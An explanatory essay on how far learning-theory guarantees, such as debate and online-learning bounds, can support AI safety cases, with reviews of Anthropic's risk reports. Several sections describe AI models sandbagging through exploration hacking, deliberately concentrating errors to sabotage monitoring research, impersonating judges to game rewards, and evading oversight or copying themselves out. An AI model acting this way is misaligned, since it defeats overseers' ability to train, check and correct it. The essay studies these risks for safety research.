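The judge of a debate does not have to follow the whole argument. Suppose one debater submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the second replies that one step relies on a library that behaves differently in the installed version. The judge only has to look up which version is installed. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle questions far too hard to solve alone.

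The safety case makes four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes errors in at most a small share ε of cases.
3. Further training while the agent is in use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

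### Reaching an equilibrium

For the first claim, Buhl and colleagues cite a result from game theory that computers can quickly find equilibria in games small enough for every strategy to fit in a table. They admit that this is weak evidence, because nobody can list the strategies of a language model. Learning theorists have proved that gradient descent finds the best solution when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but today's models usually do not meet that condition, as Pfau (2025) points out in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*.

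A developer can check whether the reward has stopped rising, but a plateau shows only that training has settled on some solution. Networks that later grokked had also seemed to finish learning, and networks that differed only in random seed settled on different solutions to the same addition task.

The reward might also level off because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up strategies that would earn much more reward. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get this evidence and call this a major gap. They also say it is "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main way for training to miss the right equilibrium.

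One proposed source of the missing evidence is singular learning theory, which studies models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Researchers would use the theory to choose small changes to a model's parameters or small additions to its training data, then measure the effect on its reward. If a slight change raised the reward sharply, the model might have been deliberately performing below its ability.

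Even people who want to use the theory claim little for it so far. Pfau said in 2025 that researchers were "pretty far from such results". Resolution is a non-profit founded in 2026 by researchers from the institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. It expects the theory to show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for. A more basic difficulty is that small disturbances only test models close to the present one, and a strategy that the model has never tried may lie far outside that range.

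### From equilibrium to few errors

The second claim requires a theorem showing that honest answers win. Beth Barnes found an early obstacle, the obfuscated argument, in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could win with a long, false argument whose flaw neither side could locate.

A standard example concerns prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no actual factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. To find a false one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which may be impractical.

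*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that the honest debater doesn't need to find the flaw. A prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover earns most of its reward by showing that an estimate is too high or too low. If one of the 100 ranges contains a factor and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover cannot improve on these estimates, so its dishonest argument earns almost nothing.

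Their theorem covers equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds. In these equilibria, the prover's average error rate on the training questions is below 5t, where t is a tolerance. The theorem assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, that the final judgements are right, and that the argument is stable.

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is whatever most studies find. If each supporting study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, so the errors grow by a factor, s, of at most 4. For a proof with 100 necessary steps, s is 100, because each step could have only a 1% chance of being wrong while the proof is certain to contain an error.

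These conditions are demanding when a debate has several levels. With d levels, the subclaims may be unanswerable on at most a share t/s^(d+1) of the questions, and the same limit applies to unstable arguments. If s = 4, d = 5 and t = 1%, each condition may fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million, and the theorem still guarantees just 95% correct answers. The debaters' payoffs, which range from −1 to 1, must also be within about 2.4 millionths of the best they could achieve, a gap that would be hard for a developer to see on a reward curve.

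The peak in double descent, where a little noise in the examples causes large errors in the predictions, shows what can happen without stability.

A prover cannot count on winning with a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their game provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Instability therefore makes debate less useful but does not let a dishonest prover win on average.

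In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who had since joined the project found and fixed the error. A safety case that cited the preprint would have relied on a false theorem, and tests of the agent might never have exposed it. The famous surprises about deep networks, by contrast, came from correct theorems that people misread or that covered something else. A machine-checked proof would guard against errors like the one in the preprint.

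The case also assumes that the judges are accurate. Random mistakes should average out during training, but a consistent bias will not, because debaters can learn to exploit it. Training would then favour whatever pleases the judge, much as OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

### Keeping the error rate low in use

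A deployed agent will meet situations that its training did not include, so the safety case has training continue throughout deployment. The developer uses debates to score everything the agent does and regularly retrains it on the results.

The theory behind the third claim is online learning, which studies learners that make decisions while they are still being trained. It measures regret, the total loss compared with a better alternative, which here is an aligned system. In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed aiming for a regret of at most

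O(ρk√T).

- ρ is the most that any single decision can cost.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.
- T is the total number of decisions.
- O(…) means "at most some constant times".

The total loss can grow no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks. Suppose no decision can cost more than $1, the delay is 100 decisions, and the constant is 1. The total loss is then at most $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents each, and at most $1 million over 100 million decisions, or one cent each.

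This is useful only when the stakes are low. If a single decision could destroy the company, ρ would be the value of the whole company, and the limit would exceed everything the company has to lose. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains why some such restriction is necessary. An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot know whether an action will be a disaster until it has tried it. The paper instead lets the agent ask a supervisor for help.

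The limit also assumes a perfect training signal. To account for an error rate of ε left by debate, Buhl and colleagues add a second term, ρεT. With ε at 0.1%, this term adds $1,000 over a million decisions and $100,000 over 100 million. It stays at a tenth of a cent per decision however long the agent runs.

Theorists have proved limits like Christiano's for convex losses but not for neural networks. Applying them to networks means assuming that retraining steadily corrects the agent, and experiments with deep networks give reasons to doubt this. Some translation models got worse when trained on more data, and fine-tuning on insecure code changed how models answered unrelated questions. Retraining an agent on this week's tasks could likewise change how it handles next week's.

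### Random failures and chosen ones

The fourth claim uses little learning theory. Experts estimate how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research, and arithmetic then shows whether it could take that many. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, because an error rate alone doesn't show where the errors will fall.

The UK AI Security Institute itself points out that standard learning theory treats failures as random draws from the same source as the data, whereas the worst case for safety is a model that can choose when to fail.

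Suppose an agent takes a million actions and ε is 0.1%, so it makes 1,000 errors. The table compares the expected harm in two invented settings.

| Setting | Errors scattered at random | Errors placed to do most harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of the actions are critical, and an error in any of them is a disaster | 0.1 disasters | 100 disasters |
| The actions make up 1,000 equal projects, and ten errors in one project ruin it | 0.0001 ruined projects | 100 ruined projects |

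In the second setting, an agent whose errors are scattered at random averages one per project, and the chance that ten land in the same project is about one in 10 million. An agent that chose where to make its errors could ruin 100 projects at the same error rate. A test that measures only the rate would give both agents the same score.

Even if the daily reset stops an agent from building up errors over several runs, the agent could still concentrate its errors on one subject. It could behave perfectly on most projects and badly on research into monitoring AI systems, for example, and still keep its average at 0.1%. The arithmetic for the fourth claim therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, which a limit on the average does not provide.

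Earlier experiments show that failures need not be scattered. The network trained on two spheres rarely misclassified random test points, but it misclassified tens of thousands of points that researchers had deliberately chosen. The late version of o3 came closer to the institute's worry, because how often it broke its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful. If a theorem showed that a model errs rarely, if ever, they think people should take seriously the possibility that the model has good intentions. They also suggest that judges may be better at catching severe errors than trivial ones, which would leave mostly harmless errors. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither follows from the theorem, and a deceptive model would try to make its worst errors the hardest to catch.

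A model could also mislead people even if its error rate were zero. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can often choose which true claims to present and how to frame and order them. It can use these choices to pursue a hidden aim even when the judge reaches the right verdict. Pfau's example is a research assistant that gives only reasonable answers but consistently steers people away from one line of research.

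### Debate in practice

The most encouraging experiment comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost all of its answers included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

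The experiment also somewhat supports the idea that incentives shape what a model learns. When the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers, training soon overrode the instruction, probably because the model could win more easily with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

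They checked whether training had settled by matching each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. After about 40% of training, neither side was consistently improving. This is useful evidence for the first claim, but the check cannot reveal a strategy that neither debater tried.

The game also needed a limit on the length of the critic's arguments, which the theory does not mention. Without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

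Adding a critic does not always help a judge reject wrong answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without any debate training. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, whereas the theorems get much of their power from debates with many levels.

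*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the closest test of the game in the safety case. Guan and Hou trained a prover and an estimator, with a billion parameters each, to debate questions about long passages. The debaters adopted strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without ordinary training reaching that equilibrium. They argue that the models' small size is not the only cause of these failures, but experiments on models this small cannot establish that. They also trained the estimator to match the correct labels rather than to beat the prover, so the game they trained was not exactly the one in the theorem.

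### How far the theory has come

In 2025 Buhl and colleagues judged their argument "not that strong with current techniques", and the UK AI Security Institute said it was far from being able to build safety cases on asymptotic guarantees. Both expect safety cases to combine such guarantees with other evidence.

Irving, who worked on both the safety case and the prover-estimator theorem, was no more confident in June 2026. He told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that methods like debate will reliably supervise an AI more capable than its supervisors. He also said obfuscated arguments still have no good solution, which is consistent with his theorem: it gives up some true arguments to defeat false ones and does not show that training will reach the equilibrium. He added that current models' debates break down after a few turns, so experiments cannot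 yet show what would happen in long debates between stronger models.

By then Irving had left the institute to help found Resolution, which warns that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. Resolution plans to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks as they are, and then try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, even if they never strictly hold. A developer who relied on such a guarantee would be extending a theorem beyond its conditions, as people did when they predicted that large networks would overfit. The developer would need separate evidence that the remaining differences between real training and the assumptions are harmless.

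## How much confidence a theory-backed safety case can carry

Anyone who relies on a proved guarantee needs to consider how likely it is that an assumption is false or the proof contains a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula that accounts for this possibility. The paper discusses particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth, but the formula applies to any argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

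### The chance that the argument is flawed

Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X|A) + P(¬A) × P(X|¬A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example, that probability is one in a billion.

1. Suppose the argument looks very solid, and the chance that it has a serious flaw is one in a thousand.
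2. Suppose that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand.
3. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.
4. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

About 99.9% of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so calculating the one in a billion more precisely would barely change the total. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high.

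A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know lives depend on the arithmetic.

One of their cases is the safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Its physicists put the yearly risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but even if such disasters were common, anyone able to ask the question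 would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held, although the flawed argument could not establish it.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory (gravity), a model (which bodies to include, and their positions, speeds and masses) and a calculation of the orbit. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose and the calculation is correct, so

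P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

| Source of error | An example from another field | An example from machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat | People assumed that training picks a typical function among those that fit the data |
| Model | The designers of a 1954 nuclear test left out the contribution of lithium-7 and got 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8 | A company treats last year's dangerous requests as a sample of next year's |
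| Calculation | One team's software used imperial units where another team's expected metric, and NASA lost a Mars probe | A bug makes a privacy program add too little noise |

Machine-checked proofs nearly eliminate mistakes in the mathematics. AI systems now write such proofs in bulk, as Claude did for software libraries, so developers can get many more of them.

Checking a proof cannot show whether next year's requests will resemble last year's. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish verification, which means showing that a program meets its specification, from validation, which means showing that a system that meets its requirements would be safe in its real surroundings. Engineers can in principle verify a program perfectly. Bloomfield and Rushby say that stating the assumptions about the surroundings is often the hardest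 and most error-prone part of the work.

How much a checked proof adds to confidence therefore depends on how likely the theory and the model are to contain errors. Suppose the chance of an error is 0.1% in the theory, 1% in the model and 1% in the calculation. The argument has a 2.1% chance of being flawed, and a perfect proof checker cuts this to 1.1%. If the chance of an error in the model is 10%, the checker only reduces the total from 11% to 10.1%. The second case is probably more realistic for an AI system that works among people.

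### A learning-theory guarantee in the formula

Suppose a theorem shows that an AI agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each year, provided the theorem's assumptions about training and use are true. The table gives the overall risk for several probabilities that the assumptions fail. All of these figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Chance that the assumptions fail | Overall risk if a failure brings a 0.1% chance of disaster | Overall risk if a failure brings a 10% chance of disaster |
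|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |

If the assumptions have a 1% chance of failing, and a failure brings a 10% chance of disaster, the risk is one in 1,000. Improving the theorem's figure from one in a million to one in a billion would still leave the risk at one in 1,000. The developer would do better to test the assumptions, or to make a failure less harmful by restricting what the agent can reach. Such restrictions move the system from the right-hand column towards the left, as long as they still work when the theorem's assumptions are false.

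Modest claims are much easier to support. In the earlier filter example, the theorem limited the miss rate to about 2.5%. If there is a 1% chance that its assumptions fail, and the filter would then miss 20% of dangerous requests, the expected miss rate rises only to about 2.7%. A theorem can therefore support a claim about a rate of a few percent even if its assumptions are somewhat doubtful.

The same doubts are far too large when the risk is a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues ask what would keep the expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, which started up near Geneva in 2008, to at most 1,000. Since the disaster would kill everyone, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.00000015. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of that quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to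 be below 0.15%. They see no basis for such a low figure, because few people would claim to know what happens when the best physics is wrong.

### Confidence in a case with many parts

A safety case usually needs many claims to be true at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies one fragment of a case about cyberattacks. The fragment's main claim is that the developer can discover a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. This requires monitors to detect the attack within a day, staff to revise the safety case within five more days, and engineers to shut the system down within one more day.

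An assessor needs seven probabilities. Three are for those claims, given the evidence. Another three are for whether each piece of evidence can be trusted, and the last is for whether the three claims together are enough. Barrett and colleagues combine them in two ways:

- **Multiply the probabilities.** If the parts are independent and each is equally likely to hold, 95% confidence overall requires a probability of 0.95^(1/7) for each, or 99.27%.
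- **Add up the doubts.** The total doubt is at most the sum of the seven separate doubts. To keep the sum at 5%, each part can have a doubt of only 0.71%, which means a confidence of 99.29%.

Overall confidence falls sharply when the probabilities for each part are lower. Barrett and colleagues first tried probabilities between 60% and 90%, which gave about 17% when multiplied. The second method gave no confidence at all, because the doubts added up to more than 100%. A case with 30 parts would need 99.83% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, and 95% is too low when the harm would be catastrophic.

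The safety case based on debate has four main claims, each with its own assumptions, and its designers call one gap in the evidence major. Proving a theorem would make one part of the case certain without strengthening the others.

### Independent arguments and shared assumptions

Several arguments for the same conclusion can give more confidence than any one of them, because the conclusion holds if at least one is sound. Ord and colleagues praise Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for offering three arguments that the collider would not create a dangerous black hole. First, several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would vanish at once. Second, a black hole that lasted would be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely. Third, lasting black holes without charge would either grow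 too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Suppose each of three arguments has an independent 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But if they also depend on a common assumption, all three fail together if that assumption is false.

| Number of arguments | Chance that all fail, with no shared assumption | With a shared assumption that has a 0.1% chance of being false | With a shared assumption that has a 1% chance of being false |
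|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 1.0001% |

If there is a 1% chance that the shared assumption is false, three arguments that depend on it are about as reliable as one argument without that doubt. Further arguments that depend on the same assumption add almost no reliability.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on a chain of claims that must all be true. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget might support detection, revision and shutdown. If a budget cut with a 0.7% chance of happening would break all seven parts, and nothing else could break any of them, the whole fragment would be 99.3% likely to hold. To decide whether a common cause raises or lowers confidence in a case, an assessor therefore has to know whether the case's parts back each other up or must all hold.

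Reviewers can share blind spots too. In 2007 a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider exploded during a test. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that the unit's designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces and that four engineering reviews missed the error. If each review had an independent 10% chance of missing it, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 cases, so the reviewers probably shared some assumption.

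Johnson also describes how the collider's defenders changed their argument about black holes. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 two teams showed that this collider might. A 2003 report by CERN, which runs the collider, then argued that any black holes would evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it. The 2008 analysis followed. The group CERN set up to assess the risk consisted of five physicists from its own theory division. Johnson stresses that none of this makes the collider dangerous. But agreement among risk assessors who have a stake in the answer is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders.

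### Objections to the numbers

One objection is that if every argument might be flawed, we could never rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. This answer doesn't help the developer of a powerful AI agent, because people have described specific ways such an agent could cause a catastrophe.

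Their own argument might also be wrong. They reply that even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows what numbers to put in. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as a panel of experts that estimate each probability, see one another's reasons and revise their estimates. Outsiders could repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. But repeating it can produce the same wrong estimate, and models trained on much the same text are likely to make the same mistakes.

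The calculated confidence may also fall when a safety case improves, as when a developer splits a vague claim into five precise ones and admits a small doubt about each. Barrett and colleagues report that the method they used lets an assessor raise the figure by hand to correct for this, but the correction is subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby, who designed the method, advise using these valuations mainly for less critical systems.

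Some doubts may not have a usable probability. In the cyberattack case, the developer monitors for new kinds of attack because it cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined. If the monitoring might fail, an assessor has to estimate the harm from an unimagined attack that goes unnoticed, and has no record to base the estimate on.

British safety law offers an alternative that depends less on such estimates. It requires whoever is responsible for a risk to make it as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI, partly because multiplying a tiny probability by the loss of everyone's future gives an answer that seems infinite. Applying the principle still requires a rough comparison of costs and risks, but not a believable value for the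 total expected loss.

These objections count less against using the arithmetic to decide what to work on than against using a calculated confidence as the verdict on a system. The table for the learning-theory guarantee shows that better evidence for the assumptions would help more than a sharper theorem, and this holds for a wide range of invented values.

### Can tests replace theory?

Theory adds little for the hardest claims, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of deep networks cannot support those claims either. American regulators crash cars at 35 miles per hour and infer that passengers would also survive slower crashes. Newton's second law justifies the inference, because a smaller deceleration means a smaller force. Drug regulators rely on biological theory when they choose patients for a trial and set doses by weight. In both cases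 a theory of cause and effect links the test to later use, and Stanovsky and colleagues say that deep learning has no such theory.

Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with six requests, and it classifies all of them correctly. But every dangerous request in the test contained the word "help", and no safe one did, so the toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word. If so, it would answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". Stanovsky and colleagues want regulators to require human oversight of every high-risk use, however well a model does in tests, and warning labels for other uses.

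A large random sample of real requests shows how often the toy will fail on further requests from the same source, whatever it has learned, so Stanovsky and colleagues go too far in claiming that no benchmark of any size can show how a model will behave. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anybody explained how it relieves pain. Stanovsky and colleagues are right about new kinds of request, because sampling doesn't link those to the requests already tested, and a developer would need some other theory to do so.

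Rare failures are a second difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb that complements the 3/n limit. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. One way to derive this is to assume that every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before testing.

1. The chance of n trials without a failure is then 1/(n+1), and the chance of 2n is 1/(2n+1).
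2. So the chance of n more clean trials after the first n is (n+1)/(2n+1), which is close to one half when n is large.

Engineers can justify more confidence when they have reasons besides testing to trust a system. Suppose their understanding of the design makes them 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults. After n clean trials, the chance that the next 10n will also be clean is at least about 96%, whatever failure rate the system would have if it were faulty. If their initial confidence is only 50%, this lower bound drops to about 60%. Most of the final confidence comes from their understanding of the design, and the tests add a little.

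Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this makes it possible to introduce a new aircraft safely. In its first year a small fleet may fly only 100,000 hours, for which 10,000 hours of testing can be enough. That year's record then supports the next, larger fleet. They doubt that systems built by machine learning qualify, because nobody can give the reasons for the initial 95%. Those reasons may be the most valuable thing a better theory of deep learning could provide. AI developers also replace their models within months, so a model seldom builds up a long record before its successor starts from zero.

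### Engineers who built first

Steam engines and aircraft are the best evidence that people can make a technology safe before they have a theory of it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, after testing about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, but Ludwig Prandtl didn't publish a practical theory of a whole wing's lift until 1918.

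In place of a full theory, engineers used margins, building boilers to withstand several times their working pressure so that a moderate error in their estimates would do no harm. They also learned from many accidents. In 1865 the boilers of the American steamboat *Sultana* exploded, and more than 1,100 people died. So Stanovsky and colleagues' demand for a causal theory is too strict as a general rule about technology, but thousands of people died while engineers worked without one.

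Bloomfield and Rushby note that even early builders of houses, boats and bridges relied on some understanding of stress and failure. Gaps in that understanding could make test results misleading. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight, one after 1,290 flights and the other after 900, because repeated changes of cabin pressure had cracked the metal. The manufacturer had tested a cabin section through more than 15,000 pressure cycles. Investigators concluded that an earlier test at very high pressure had probably strengthened that section, so it outlasted the cabins in service.

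A safety margin requires a measurable quantity, such as the thickness of a boiler's plate, that makes the system safer when changed in one direction. Nobody has found such a quantity for a language model, and double descent shows that adding data or parameters can make a model worse before it makes it better. A developer can still add margins around the model, for example by giving an agent less access than its tests would justify.

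Learning from accidents requires people to survive them, notice them and trace their causes. It is a reasonable way to improve a customer-service chatbot, whose mistakes are mostly small and visible. It is much less suitable for an agent that could sabotage research without anyone noticing, or whose first serious failure could be catastrophic. Some models can also recognize that they are being tested, so unlike a boiler, they may behave differently during an inspection.

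### What Anthropic's safety arguments rest on

Anthropic publishes its reasons for thinking that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, tests of the model's behaviour, and evidence that the model could not undermine those tests. The sabotage argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, from the same month, has much the same structure.

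An online commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains the version Anthropic published in August. The company lists eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm, such as hiding flaws in code or copying itself to outside computers, and then makes eight claims about why the risk is low. As the commentary describes them, none of these claims depends on a theorem about training.

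The first claim is that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight in secret. Several of the other claims depend on it, because they treat the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that there is none. For example, the company offers four lines of argument that its newest models are not severely misaligned in all they do. One is that earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment, and another is that the behavioural tests give misalignment many opportunities to appear. These two arguments are not independent, because both assume that a misaligned model would be caught. If that assumption has a 1% chance of being false, more arguments of this type cannot reduce the doubt below 1%.

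Another of the eight claims depends on four steps. A model that tries to do harm will probably try repeatedly, some attempts will probably happen where monitors can see them, the monitors will probably detect at least one, and staff will probably then prevent the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold 66% of the time. The commentary calls the company's argument that it has listed enough dangers unsatisfying, because it amounts to having thought hard and found no others. Such a list cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of.

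Outside reviewers have questioned other parts. Anthropic gave METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, an unredacted version of the sabotage report. In a separate document, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, up to 17% of the staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. The survey also measured employees' beliefs about the model rather than testing it directly.

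Events since then show why an argument from experience needs frequent revision. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored use inside the company, after an initial 24-hour review, and concludes that developers should rely more on gradual release and monitoring. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody noticed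 for eleven months, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts.

No theorem about training would have revealed that gap, because the fault was in a safeguard outside the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls some of the disclosures alarming but credits the company for publishing facts it could have withheld. Since April, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a trust that oversees the company can request outside reviews of these reports, and the reviewers need its approval. This addresses part of the problem that Johnson saw at CERN, although the company still proposes the reviewers.

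### Criticism from assurance specialists

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late, but they also criticize how people write them. One published template lists evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without arguing why the evidence supports the claim. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision already made. They also object to separate safety cases for separate stages of training, because decisions at one stage can create dangers at another.

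Feakins and colleagues take their remedy from older industries. Developers would keep a log of every known hazard from the start of a project, record what they did to remove or reduce each one, and name a person who accepts the risk that remains. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose networks, so they don't think proofs will replace this work. A theorem would be one entry in the log, alongside a list of its assumptions and the name of someone responsible for checking them.

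Bloomfield and Rushby would rely even less on theories about the network. The traditional standard requires near-complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to surround the network with simpler systems that engineers can understand and verify, such as a few lines of code that stop a water pump whatever the AI commands. This works best when a simple guard can recognize danger. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognize pedestrians, which itself requires machine learning, and a guard for a chatbot has to recognize harmful advice.

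A theorem about training could still strengthen a case like Anthropic's if it did not depend on the company's ability to catch a model that hides its behaviour. The debate guarantee does not yet meet that condition, because it requires evidence that the model is not secretly avoiding strategies that training would reward. A model that could evade oversight might also be able to avoid those strategies undetected. The theorem and the behavioural tests would then fail together, so an assessor could not multiply their chances of failure to get a much smaller one.
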